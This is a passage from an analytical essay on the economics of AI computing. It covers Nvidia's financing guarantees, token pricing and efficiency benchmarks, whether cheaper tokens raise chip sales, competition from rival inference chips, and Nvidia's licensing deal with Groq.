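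The Ohio guarantee covers land, power and building shells for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. The guarantee works out at about $25 billion per gigawatt, well above the $15 billion to $17 billion that Huang gave Thompson for these items in March. Higher costs, interest or a margin for overruns could explain the difference. The guarantee doesn't cover the computers and other equipment to fill the site, which by Huang's figures would cost another $150 billion to $180 billion.

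In exchange for the guarantee, OpenAI agreed that the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The guarantee is therefore partly a way of winning a customer that might otherwise have bought some of its chips elsewhere.

The guarantee suggests that sites were scarce, which would support the claim of a shortage. Huang said in March that the industry most needed land, power and buildings, and here Nvidia was helping a customer to get them. But the guarantee also suggests that OpenAI's expected revenue alone was not enough for the people financing this site, which would be evidence against the demand. OpenAI could presumably have found a site without Nvidia if lenders had been confident that it could pay rent for 20 years.

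Larger figures for Nvidia's commitments have also circulated, because they count more kinds of promise.

| Total | What it includes | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| $118 billion | The most Nvidia could owe under its guarantees in October 2026 | International Business Times |
| Over $170 billion | Guarantees and other support for new data centers, and stakes in AI clouds, after the July quarter | Parekh |
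| $581 billion | Supply commitments, power guarantees, leases, and stakes in start-ups and neoclouds, in August 2026 | Tunguz |

Parekh's figure comes from The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, which compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. The figure combines $164.5 billion in guarantees and commitments with more than $7 billion in investments. If the $164.5 billion includes the August guarantees, as its size suggests, about $56 billion of it takes other forms, such as promises to rent computing. The largest part would then be for Ohio, where the tenant is OpenAI, not a neocloud.

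Tunguz's total is a poor measure of support for customers. Nearly half of it, $279 billion, is what Nvidia had promised to buy from its own suppliers, which doesn't help customers pay. Those commitments are a serious risk if sales fall, and they had grown to $390 billion by October.

### Nvidia's reply

Kress answered the charge of circularity on the August earnings call. "We're not making loans," she said, and "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits". As Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement for neoclouds, banks are willing to lend because Nvidia has agreed to pay for a set share of the data center if necessary. Nvidia then receives part of the rent from any capacity that customers take beyond that share. Nvidia therefore gets "paid twice", in Kress's words, for the hardware and from the rent.

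Suppose a data center has 100 racks and Nvidia has promised to pay for 60 of them if nobody else does. If customers rent 90, Nvidia pays nothing and collects a share of the rent on 30. If customers rent only 40, Nvidia has to pay for 20. Nvidia therefore earns extra income when demand for AI computing is strong and has to pay when demand is weak, which is also when it would be selling fewer racks.

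Kress is right that this is not a loan, and outside lenders risk their own money. But Nvidia's promise is one of the "merits" they consider. If a bank lends because Nvidia has agreed to pay for 60 racks, the loan isn't evidence that the bank expects customers to want them.

She also said that Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable", so another business can use the machines if a partner's plans change. This answer depends on the shortage that Huang described. If one neocloud fails while chips are short, another company can take over its racks, and Nvidia may lose very little. The answer is much weaker if demand falls everywhere, because every neocloud would then be looking for new tenants at once.

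By November Nvidia was emphasizing the conditions on its guarantee for the Ohio site. Kress, by then also interim chief executive, said it applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, Technopolis News reports. The guarantee also grows as construction proceeds, so Nvidia's exposure at any moment can be far below $118 billion. Kress added that Nvidia would remain selective about further deals, according to International Business Times. The guarantee's conditions protect Nvidia from paying for a campus that nobody starts to build, but they offer less protection if a customer completes one and can't fill it.

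Nvidia has also sought outside capital. It announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR for independent financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, though it noted that final agreements were still to come. Nvidia has also signed data center leases itself, which run for about 15 years and start between early 2027 and early 2029, and it expects to pass them on to other companies. Outside capital would make the financing less circular. It would also make sales depend more on investors' confidence, because the need to raise so much implies that customers' payments don't already cover the machines.

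The analyst Dan Ives was more optimistic in August. He told Fortune (Estrada, 2026) that the problem of debt and bond yields was "not going away", but that Nvidia's results showed AI was making money sooner than expected. The results do show that Nvidia is making money, but its revenue is a cost to its customers, and whether they earn that money back depends on their own sales.

This financing doesn't mean that Nvidia's past sales were fictitious. Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees, and the Ohio site was still under construction, so Nvidia's support for that project can't have paid for racks already delivered. Guarantees may have helped smaller partners borrow, and equity and slower payment may have helped more directly. The objection matters most for future sales, which depend increasingly on buyers who need this kind of help.

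### How much users pay for

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it 1.8 times its whole computing bill, including research. Out of every $100 they paid, about $55 went on computing, of which less than about $18 paid for serving those customers. The remaining $45 of revenue was available for staff and everything else.

The bill then rose sharply, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At the first half's average pace, revenue for the quarter would have been about $8 billion, so the company needed to keep growing just to cover its computing. If the run-rate continued to rise by $1 billion a week, as in the second row of the earlier table, third-quarter revenue would have been about $13 billion.

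Huang's figures give a rough idea of what users across the industry would have to pay. A trillion dollars of racks and other computing equipment would require about another $400 billion for land, power and buildings. If the owners recover the cost of the equipment over five years and the rest over 15, they need about $227 billion a year, before electricity, staff, interest or profit. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's bill is nearly $40 billion a year, so it would take almost six customers of that size, all using only Nvidia's machines, to cover the $227 billion.

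Not all of the money has to come from people who buy tokens. Kress attributed roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity to search, advertising and other existing work, which hyperscalers already know how to make money from. If half the racks did that work, the rest would need about $114 billion a year, or three customers the size of Anthropic in the third quarter. That is large but not absurd for an industry growing this fast.

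Borrowing costs can change the answer considerably. A company that buys $100 of equipment and repays the loan in equal installments over five years pays about $24 a year at 7% interest and about $30 at 15%, a level that CoreWeave's bond yields passed in October. A neocloud paying 15% would need about a fifth more revenue from the same racks to cover their cost than one paying 7%. New loans secured on chips may carry rates below 15%.

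## If tokens get cheaper, why would chip sales rise?

Whether a rack pays for itself depends on how many tokens it generates and the price of each token. Each Nvidia generation produces more tokens per dollar than the last, so customers could buy fewer racks and still get all the tokens they want. Huang expected them to buy more, and he gave two reasons in the keynote without separating them. The first was that data centers have a fixed supply of power, so their owners will pay more for machines that earn more from it. The second was that when computing gets cheaper, people use so much more of it that their total spending rises.

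### A factory with fixed power

"A one gigawatt factory will never become two," Huang said, according to NVIDIA's transcript. If the owner can't get more power, the site's revenue per second is

power × tokens per second per watt × price per token

and only the last two terms can change. Nvidia had reasoned this way before. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company said that better energy efficiency "translates to revenues as data centers are power limited". By August 2026, Huang had shortened this to "compute is revenue" in Nvidia's results announcement.

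The owner can use the power to generate more tokens in total or deliver them faster to each user, because larger batches of requests raise total output but make every user wait longer. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, measures this trade-off with an open benchmark called InferenceX. In one configuration in its *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. To earn the same per GPU, the owner would have to charge about 30 times as much for the fast tokens, or almost $90 per million if slow ones sold for $3.

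Huang's price list follows the same pattern. Slow tokens from a small model would be free. Prices would rise with larger models, longer inputs and higher speeds, to $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens, and "maybe one day" to $150 for a service fast enough for urgent work or very long research.

### What the fivefold gain depends on

Vera Rubin's fivefold revenue advantage comes from Huang's gigawatt example, which has four equal tiers, but he didn't say how many tokens each tier would generate. The figures below use his prices, with $45 for the premium tier, and his claim that Rubin generates ten times as many tokens where they are worth most, but the token outputs are invented.

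| Tier | Price per million | Blackwell output (millions) | Blackwell revenue | Rubin output (millions) | Rubin revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 200 | $0 | 400 | $0 |
| Medium | $3 | 100 | $300 | 200 | $600 |
| High | $6 | 50 | $300 | 100 | $600 |
| Premium | $45 | 8 | $360 | 80 | $3,600 |
| Total | | | $960 | | $4,800 |

Three quarters of Rubin's revenue comes from the premium tier, and that revenue depends on demand at $45 growing tenfold. If demand only doubles, the site earns $1,920, twice as much as with Blackwell. Using the idle power for the $6 tier would raise that to 2.5 times as much, provided there are buyers at that price.

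Some people do pay such prices. On 7 February, five weeks before Huang's speech, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic's new "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 cost $150 per million tokens written, six times the normal price, for 2.5 times the speed. Fast mode on a later model, Opus 4.8, cost $50, according to Anthropic's documentation. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a price of $40 for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work, down from $50 for the previous version, and $80 for that model's fast mode. So there is a market near Huang's $45, but the top price has fallen.

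High prices also don't guarantee high profits, because fast tokens cost more to make. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) estimated the cost of running DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, on Blackwell chips. At 50 tokens a second per user, a million output tokens cost about $0.56. At 125 tokens a second, they cost around $4, about seven times as much for 2.5 times the speed. If Anthropic's models behave similarly, its sixfold surcharge in February may have covered little more than the extra cost.

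When anyone can host a model, competition keeps its price fairly close to cost. By the same estimates, the cloud provider Crusoe charged $5.40 per million output tokens from DeepSeek R1 and spent at most about $2.96 to generate them. Providers can charge the prices in Huang's premium tier only for a service that rivals can't easily match.

The natural customers for fast tokens are people for whom waiting is expensive. Patel and colleagues give the example of coding agents that need a $3.3 million Nvidia rack to test their work. If the agents run 2.5 times slower, the company needs 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work, which costs nearly $5 million more. The surcharge for fast tokens is small by comparison. But few companies have agents that tie up equipment this expensive, and it's not obvious that those few would use a quarter of every data center's power.

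### The $7,500 researcher

Huang's example of a premium customer was a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day. At $150 per million, this costs $7,500 a day, or about $1.7 million over 230 working days. He said that was "not even a thing" for a research team, apparently meaning the team would hardly notice the cost.

He was closer to right than he may have sounded. The SemiAnalysis team that runs InferenceX was already spending a combined $6,000 a day on Claude in February. By mid-August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers were each using more than $7,000 of inference a day at list prices.

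The arithmetic is doubtful, however, because it prices every token as if the model had written it. In the 50-round coding session from the earlier comparison, the model wrote less than 1% of the tokens, and nearly all the rest were stored text that it reread at a discount. Fifty million tokens is about 14 such sessions. At February's fast-mode prices and a 90% discount for stored text, they would cost about $250, a thirtieth of Huang's $7,500. To spend that much on output alone, the researcher's agents would have to write as much every day as the model would in 2,000 of those sessions.

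### How much more efficient the machines are

Huang said Blackwell generates 35 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper, the previous generation. Better transistors alone, he said, would have given perhaps 1.5 times as many. He added that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had accused him of "sandbagging", saying the real figure was 50 times. Huang said the output of a one-gigawatt site would rise 350-fold in two years, from 2 million to 700 million tokens a second.

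Outside tests confirm large gains, but their size varies enormously with the conditions. Patel and colleagues compared Hopper and Blackwell on DeepSeek R1 in February 2026. Nvidia later published results for newer models in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. In July, the neocloud CoreWeave released the first measurements of Vera Rubin. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares them with up-to-date results for GB300, the later version of the Blackwell rack.

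| Comparison | Gain | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to Blackwell, per megawatt | 10× | InferenceX's predecessor, 2025 | Nvidia |
| Hopper to Blackwell, per megawatt | up to 50× | fast service, early 2026 | NVIDIA |
| Hopper to Blackwell, per watt | up to 10×, 20× and 25× | Kimi K2.6, GLM5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | NVIDIA |
| Hopper to Blackwell, per GPU | up to 100× | 116 tokens a second per user, 4-bit against 8-bit numbers | Patel and colleagues |
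| Hopper to Blackwell, per GPU | up to 65× | 8-bit numbers on both | Patel and colleagues |
| Hopper to Blackwell, per dollar | 9.7× | 40 tokens a second per user | Patel and colleagues |
| Hopper to Blackwell, per dollar | 65× | 116 tokens a second per user | Patel and colleagues |
| Blackwell to Rubin, per megawatt | 10× | about 150 tokens a second per user, Blackwell with 2025 software | CoreWeave |
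| Blackwell to Rubin, per megawatt | about 2× | up to 100 tokens a second per user, current software | Ibarra and colleagues |
| Blackwell to Rubin, per megawatt | about 4× | about 200 tokens a second per user, current software | Ibarra and colleagues |

The biggest gains over Hopper are measured at speeds it can barely reach. A Hopper server can serve only a few users at 116 tokens a second, so almost any newer machine compares well at that speed. At a slightly higher speed Hopper could serve no one, and the ratio would be infinite. Typical providers of DeepSeek R1 were serving it at around 35 tokens a second. For an ordinary service, a tenfold gain per dollar from Hopper to Blackwell is therefore a better guide than 35-fold or 50-fold.

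The tenfold gain depends just as much on CoreWeave's baseline, a Blackwell rack running 2025 software that no one would choose to run today. Most of the gain disappears when Blackwell runs current software. If the premium tier of the hypothetical data center gets a fourfold gain and the rest stays the same, Vera Rubin's revenue advantage falls from 5-fold to 2.75-fold.

These tests may be unfair to Rubin because they use a fairly small model and short texts, with 8,000 tokens read and 1,000 written. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's larger and faster memory to help more with very large models and with agents' long conversations. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports a later company claim of up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300, and up to 35 times lower token costs. Like the earlier claims, these figures are maximums and don't show how much a typical customer would gain.

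None of the tests closely resembles everyday use. InferenceX ran DeepSeek R1 on random text and did not let the chips reuse stored text, which makes up most of what an agent reads. Even so, an Nvidia brochure cites the benchmark as showing a nearly 50-fold gain "in real-world workloads". SemiAnalysis ran the comparison with Hopper independently, though Nvidia lent it machines and helped tune them. The Rubin figures are weaker evidence because they came from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips and used a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues say they had not verified the results.

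The 350-fold figure may come from multiplying the 35-fold gain for Blackwell by the tenfold gain Huang claimed for Rubin's most valuable tier. Based on CoreWeave's data, a gigawatt would produce about 96 million output tokens a second if each user received 300 a second. Reaching 700 million would require slower service for each user, a smaller model or a count that includes input tokens.

If a site did run at 700 million tokens a second, it would generate 1.8 quadrillion a month. Two such sites would generate more than the 3.2 quadrillion that all of Google's products processed in May 2026. Finding buyers for that many tokens would be hard without a price cut.

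### When a lower price raises spending

Greater efficiency can raise total use of a resource. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. But higher token use alone isn't enough to raise Nvidia's sales. If the price of a token falls by a factor of k and people use v times as many, their spending changes by a factor of v / k, so it rises only if v is greater than k.

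Suppose a software company runs 100 coding sessions a day at $1.73 each, for a daily bill of $173. The price then falls tenfold, and the company starts an agent on every bug report, has several agents try each repair, and keeps the best result. It now runs 2,000 sessions a day, so v is 20 and the daily bill doubles to $346.

A retailer with a support chatbot may react differently. It pays $700 a month to answer 100,000 customer questions at 0.7 cents each. When the price falls tenfold, customers don't ask more questions, but the retailer lets the chatbot write answers three times as long. So v is 3, and the monthly bill drops to $210.

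Both customers use more tokens after the price cut, so a rising token count alone can't confirm Huang's claim. He expected the overall market to behave like the software company. According to Quartr, Nvidia told analysts the day after the speech that token costs would keep falling with each generation and that every segment, from free to high-end, was growing exponentially. For chip sales to rise, that growth has to outpace the fall in token costs.

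For Nvidia, the relevant k is the gain in tokens per dollar of hardware, which may not lower the prices users pay. If a laboratory's costs fall tenfold and it keeps its prices the same, users have no new reason to buy more tokens, so the laboratory can serve them with a tenth of the racks and keep the savings. Nvidia needs its customers either to cut prices enough to attract more use, or to spend the savings on larger models and more research.

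Some of the savings don't require new chips. DeepSeek R1 can propose several tokens at a time and then check them in one pass. Patel and colleagues found that turning this on cut the cost of fast service on a GB300 rack from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. Huang showed a software update that raised the output of an unchanged system sevenfold. Such updates make Nvidia's machines more attractive, but they also let racks already installed do several times as much work. Unless demand grows enough to absorb the extra output, customers will need fewer racks.

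### Two promises that pull against each other

Nvidia promises its customers both cheaper tokens and more revenue. The brochure says that higher output at fixed power "lowers cost per token and expands revenue", and an Nvidia blog post equates a 15-fold gain in performance with a 15-fold gain in revenue. The second claim holds only if customers sell 15 times as many tokens at the same price.

The first company with Vera Rubin can get this result because it competes with sites that run Blackwell, so it can sell at prices that reflect Blackwell's higher costs. Huang's advice to customers, "you should get there as soon as you can", makes sense for an early buyer. Once most of its rivals have Vera Rubin too, they can all afford to charge less. If a site's output rises fivefold and the price halves, its revenue is 2.5 times what it was with Blackwell. If the price falls to a fifth, its revenue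 is the same as before.

Buyers still have to upgrade to the new racks to keep up with one another, because a Blackwell site would earn a fifth as much as before. This can be excellent for Nvidia for several years. It is much less good for the buyers, who can keep upgrading only if the token market keeps growing or someone else funds them.

### The evidence from prices and sales

Investors had an early chance to apply the condition in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 at a far lower price, and DeepSeek had reported spending only a few million dollars on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value. Many investors evidently concluded that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them.

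Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025, 62% higher than a year before. In the quarter to July 2026, revenue was $96.2 billion, up 106%, with a gross margin of 75%. If cheaper models had mainly let customers do the same work with fewer chips, sales should have slowed.

This doesn't prove that low prices caused the growth. R1 was also a reasoning model, so it helped spread a technique that uses many more tokens per answer. Coding agents improved a lot in the same period, and people would have wanted more tokens even at the old price. AI labs also bought chips for research, which can raise Nvidia's sales even if nobody buys more tokens.

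Nvidia's sales show that total demand grew faster than efficiency. Its data center revenue rose about 3.4-fold between early 2024 and early 2026. If each dollar spent on Blackwell bought about ten times as many tokens as a dollar spent on Hopper, the machines sold in early 2026 could generate about 34 times as many tokens as those sold two years earlier. Customers bought that extra capacity, though not necessarily all for inference.

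Better algorithms further increase the growth in token use needed to sustain chip sales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the computing a year later. The estimate is about developing models, not token prices, but a smaller model of equal ability is also cheaper to run. If smaller models cut running costs sixfold in a year, and better hardware cut them another threefold, users who were happy with last year's ability would have to use 18 times as many tokens to keep spending the same.

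Most of the growth in spending probably doesn't come from such users. In February 2026, Anthropic's frontier model, Opus 4.6, cost $25 per million output tokens at normal speed. In November, Fable 5.2 cost $40. The price of a given service had fallen, as fast mode shows, but the best model had become more expensive. Customers who switched to Fable 5.2 used the progress to get better tokens instead of cheaper ones. This fits Huang's idea of a market divided into grades, and it means spending can rise with a much smaller increase in volume than the efficiency figures suggest.

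It also makes the forecast depend on further improvement in the models. If next year's best model is only slightly better than this year's, customers have less reason to pay for it, and falling prices for the older grades matter much more. A price cut on a single product would best show how customers respond to lower prices. Anthropic cut the price of fast mode to a third between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so spending on it rose only if customers used more than three times as many of these tokens. Anthropic would know whether they did, but the newer model was presumably also better, so the lower price may not account for all of any increase in use.

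### What Nvidia earns from a gigawatt

With power scarce, Nvidia can also increase its sales by charging more for the machines that run on each gigawatt. In one reported comparison, its revenue per gigawatt rises 60%, from $25 billion for Grace Blackwell to $40 billion for Vera Rubin.

Huang's own figures suggest a smaller rise. On the November 2025 earnings call, he put Nvidia's part of a gigawatt site at $20 billion to $25 billion for Hopper and about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell, and said Rubin's would probably be higher. The reported $25 billion is therefore the top of his range for Hopper. The site costs he gave Thompson in March leave $33 billion to $45 billion for all the equipment, so the reported $40 billion for Vera Rubin is plausible if Nvidia supplies most of it. The rise from Grace Blackwell to Vera Rubin would then be about a third, from $30 billion to $40 billion.

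Higher rack prices offset part of the fall in the cost per token. Suppose an owner spreads the cost of Nvidia's equipment over five years and $16 billion for land, power and buildings over 15. Excluding electricity and interest, a Vera Rubin site then costs about $9.1 billion a year, while a Grace Blackwell site costs $7.1 billion if its Nvidia equipment costs $30 billion, or $6.1 billion if the equipment costs $25 billion. If Rubin doubles the output, as in the tests at ordinary speeds, the cost per token is 36% lower than at the $7.1 billion site and 25% lower than at the $6.1 billion site. With four times the output, it is about two thirds lower in either case.

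Ibarra and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. They estimate that the full cost of owning a Rubin GPU is $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for one in a GB300 rack and $1.84 for one in the older GB200. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, they find that Rubin's tokens cost about a third less than GB200's.

These savings are much smaller than the tenfold and 35-fold figures in Nvidia's announcements, so token use doesn't have to grow as much for spending to rise. If tokens get a third cheaper, spending rises once customers use more than 1.5 times as many. But the site's owner has less room to cut prices. If output doubles and the price of a token halves, a Vera Rubin site brings in the same revenue as a Grace Blackwell site but costs its owner 28% to 49% more each year.

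## Would inference spending go to Nvidia or to rival chips?

If a new Nvidia rack cuts the cost of a token by only a third, its buyer has reason to check what other chips would cost. Huang's argument depends on those buyers choosing Nvidia anyway. Nvidia's chips have dominated training, but in inference they face more competition, from CPUs and from custom processors such as Google's, according to Reuters' *Nvidia bets on AI inference as chip revenue opportunity hits $1 trillion* (2026). A shift from training to inference would therefore move spending to a market where Nvidia has more rivals.

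### Why inference is easier for rivals to win

The chips in a training run all adjust the same parameters, so one faulty chip can hold up the rest, and a buyer who tries a rival's chips has to trust them with the whole run. Inference is easier to divide. A company with 1,000 racks can put a copy of its model on ten racks from another supplier, send them 1% of its traffic and compare the bills. If the new racks fail, the other 990 can take over their traffic.

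This advantage has shrunk as models have grown. A large model no longer fits on one chip, so a rival also needs a fast network between the chips that hold each copy. But each copy may need only a few dozen chips, while a training cluster can have hundreds of thousands.

Inference also depends less on Nvidia's CUDA software than training does. Researchers constantly write new code for experiments, and most of them learned to write it with CUDA. A finished model repeats the same operations for every token, so engineers can adapt it to a new chip once and spread the cost over trillions of tokens. Customers don't see which chip produced their answer.

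For example, a company might spend $1 billion a year on serving one model. If a rival's chips cost 20% less per token, moving half the traffic to them saves $100 million, more than enough to pay a team of engineers to adapt the model. A laboratory that spends the same $1 billion on 2,000 experiments would save only $100,000 on each one it moved. Paying two engineers for three months to adapt that experiment could cost more than that.

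Flexibility is also worth less in inference than in training. A company that serves a popular model knows what it will run next week, so it can choose a less flexible chip that generates tokens faster or more cheaply.

In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned Huang about competition from custom chips. Huang replied that AI models will keep changing. According to notes on the interview by bsbarkur (2026) in *YouTube Research*, he argued that large gains come from rewriting the algorithms in every generation, for instance with new kinds of attention, and that this requires a programmable chip. Nvidia also assigns its own engineers to its biggest AI customers, and Huang said they can double the speed of a customer's software.

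The second point is only partly reassuring for Nvidia. If customers need Nvidia's engineers to get full speed from its chips, then CUDA alone isn't enough, and a rival with good engineers could offer the same service. Google and Amazon have such engineers, though a small start-up may not.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Nvidia's advantage never really came from CUDA. He thinks the largest gains come from designing the model, its software and the chip together. DeepSeek shaped its model's blocks of parameters to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and it runs poorly on Google's chips. OpenAI's models use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token than Anthropic's do, which gives the two companies reason to prefer different hardware.

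If Patel is right, a model tends to stay on the kind of chip its developers designed it for. That would help Nvidia with open models, which many companies download and run, as long as developers keep designing them for its chips. Nvidia would be hurt at laboratories that design their models for another company's chips.

### Nvidia's case against a free chip

Huang says Nvidia's machines are worth a higher price because they run every kind of model at every stage, stay useful for a long time, and produce the cheapest tokens. In Nvidia's May 2026 results announcement, he called Nvidia the only platform that is available in every cloud and "powers every frontier and open source model". The claim about frontier models is exaggerated if it means they all depend on Nvidia, since Google has its own chips for its models.

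A long useful life matters to the buyer. If a flexible machine lasts five years and a specialized one becomes useless after three because models have changed, the specialized machine has to cost 40% less to match its cost per year. This supports Huang's case only if models change in ways that rivals' chips can't handle. Google's chips are programmable too, so the risk is greatest for chips that can do only one job.

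Huang claims that even a free chip can be too expensive. Comparing construction bills makes this claim look stronger than it is, because a building lasts about 15 years and the computers perhaps five. On the assumptions used earlier, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs $8 billion a year for Nvidia's equipment and about $1.1 billion a year for land, power infrastructure and buildings. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour adds roughly $0.5 billion. Free chips would have a lower cost per token if they produced more than about a sixth as many tokens as Nvidia's. With the $40 billion site from the keynote, they would still need less than 30% as many.

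A more realistic rival would charge half as much as Nvidia. It would win if it produced more than 58% as many tokens from the same power, or more than 64% with the $40 billion site.

Huang also argued to Dwarkesh Patel that a customer who avoids Nvidia by using custom chips mostly pays someone else's profit, because the makers of those chips have gross margins of about 65%, against about 70% for Nvidia. But Nvidia has been reporting a margin of about 75%. Equipment that costs $10 billion to make sells for $40 billion at that margin and for $28.6 billion at 65%. By the calculation above, the cheaper equipment needs to produce only 76% as many tokens. A company the size of Google can save billions of dollars a year this way, if its chips are good enough and it uses enough of them to cover the cost of design.

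### What Nvidia paid for Groq

Nvidia's biggest response to specialized inference chips was to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designs them. Groq announced the deal on 24 December 2025. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq can offer the technology to others. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other employees joined Nvidia. Groq kept its cloud business, which Huang told Stratechery he did not want.

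Reuters puts the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq at $17 billion, while Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, in *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq*, put it at about $20 billion. Alex Davis, the head of a firm that had invested in Groq, gave CNBC the higher figure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the $20 billion figure as accurate and reported that Groq's shareholders would receive large payments without selling their shares.

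Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which cites the company's annual report. Nvidia's quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $3.96 billion of that as still unpaid on 26 April. The $20 billion may also include future pay for the employees who moved, which accountants would normally exclude from the purchase price, but that is a guess.

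In its accounts, Nvidia valued Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to a specific asset. That is a lot of goodwill for a deal that both companies described as a license. It suggests that about 85% of the money went on things like the team's skills and what Nvidia expected to do with them.

SiliconANGLE points out that a company can avoid much of the antitrust scrutiny of an acquisition by taking a start-up's technology and staff without buying the start-up itself. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, wrote that Nvidia's non-exclusive license with Groq "may keep the fiction of competition alive", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Groq still exists, but it is unlikely to be a strong rival without the people who built its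 chips.

### How Rubin and Groq chips share the work

Groq's chip has very fast memory on the chip, but only 500 megabytes of it. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of slower memory next to the chip, or 576 times as much. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters would fit in the memory of four Rubin GPUs but fill 2,000 Groq chips.

Storing users' conversations is harder still. The 50-gigabyte cache for the 100,000-token conversation in the first section would fill 100 Groq chips. Huang told the GTC audience that this need for memory had kept Groq from reaching the mainstream.

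Nvidia's solution relies on the structure of language models, which have dozens of layers. In each layer, a token passes through two steps. Attention uses the conversation's cache, which grows with every token. The feed-forward network then processes the result with a fixed set of parameters that is the same for every user. Nvidia keeps the caches on Rubin and puts the feed-forward parameters on Groq chips.

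| Stage | What the chips have to store | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | the model and the whole prompt | Rubin |
| Decode: attention | each conversation's cache | Rubin |
| Decode: feed-forward | parameters shared by all users | Groq |

Huang told both the GTC audience and Stratechery that Rubin does the attention part of decoding as well as prefill. Reuters describes a simpler arrangement, in which Rubin does all the prefill and Groq all the decoding. In Huang's version, to write one token, the system computes attention for the first layer on Rubin, sends the result to the Groq chips for the feed-forward step, sends that result back to Rubin for the second layer, and repeats the process through the last layer.

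The data therefore crosses between the two kinds of chip many times per token. A model with 60 layers needs about 120 crossings. At 1,000 tokens a second, that leaves about 8 microseconds for each crossing and the computing that goes with it. This is why Huang mentioned a special Ethernet mode that cuts the delay by about half. If the network is slow, the Groq chips sit idle and lose the advantage of their fast memory.

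### What the deal concedes and what it gains

Huang conceded that GPUs can't do everything well. According to NVIDIA's transcript, he said the 72-GPU rack "runs out of steam and simply can't get there" for services that deliver 1,000 tokens a second instead of 400. The concession covers only the fast end of the market, but he expects prices to be highest there.

It also supports the argument of companies such as Cerebras, whose very large chips likewise keep data in fast on-chip memory. OpenAI announced a deal with Cerebras in January 2026. Huang told Stratechery that he hadn't known about the deal and would have chosen Groq's architecture anyway. Even if he was right about the architecture, Nvidia and OpenAI had separately decided that GPUs alone were too slow for some of their work.

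In return, Nvidia can sell the fast chips without losing GPU sales. Huang said Groq "couldn't deliver the results unless we paired it with Vera Rubin", so a customer who wants Groq's speed from Nvidia has to buy both. The chips also put less strain on Nvidia's supplies. Samsung makes them, and Quartr reports that Nvidia doesn't expect them to reduce its demand for high-bandwidth memory, the kind GPUs use.

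Huang suggested using Groq for about a quarter of a coding-heavy data center. The next day, Nvidia told analysts that Groq would handle 25% of inference work and add 25% to spending on computing. If an owner spends $100 on Rubin racks and adds Groq chips to a quarter of them, the chips cost another $25, as much as the racks in that quarter. That part of the site then costs twice as much, so the owner has to earn much more from its fast tokens than from ordinary ones.

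Nvidia plans at least two more generations of its Groq-based chip. The next one will support Nvidia's 4-bit number format, so holding a model will take half as many chips as it does in 8 bits. These plans suggest that Nvidia expects chips designed only for inference to be needed even after GPUs improve.

### Google, Amazon and the Anthropic exception

Google is the largest rival. It designs its TPUs, or tensor processing units, with help from Broadcom, a company that turns customers' designs into finished chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google has computing equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs provide almost 4 million of that (likely range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Amazon also designs its own chips, called Trainium, but Epoch AI finds that Nvidia still supplies most of the AI computing at the big cloud companies other than Google.

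Anthropic is the most important outside customer for both Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, and in April 2026 it agreed to buy several gigawatts more from Google and Broadcom. It also uses a very large cluster of Trainium chips that Amazon built for it.

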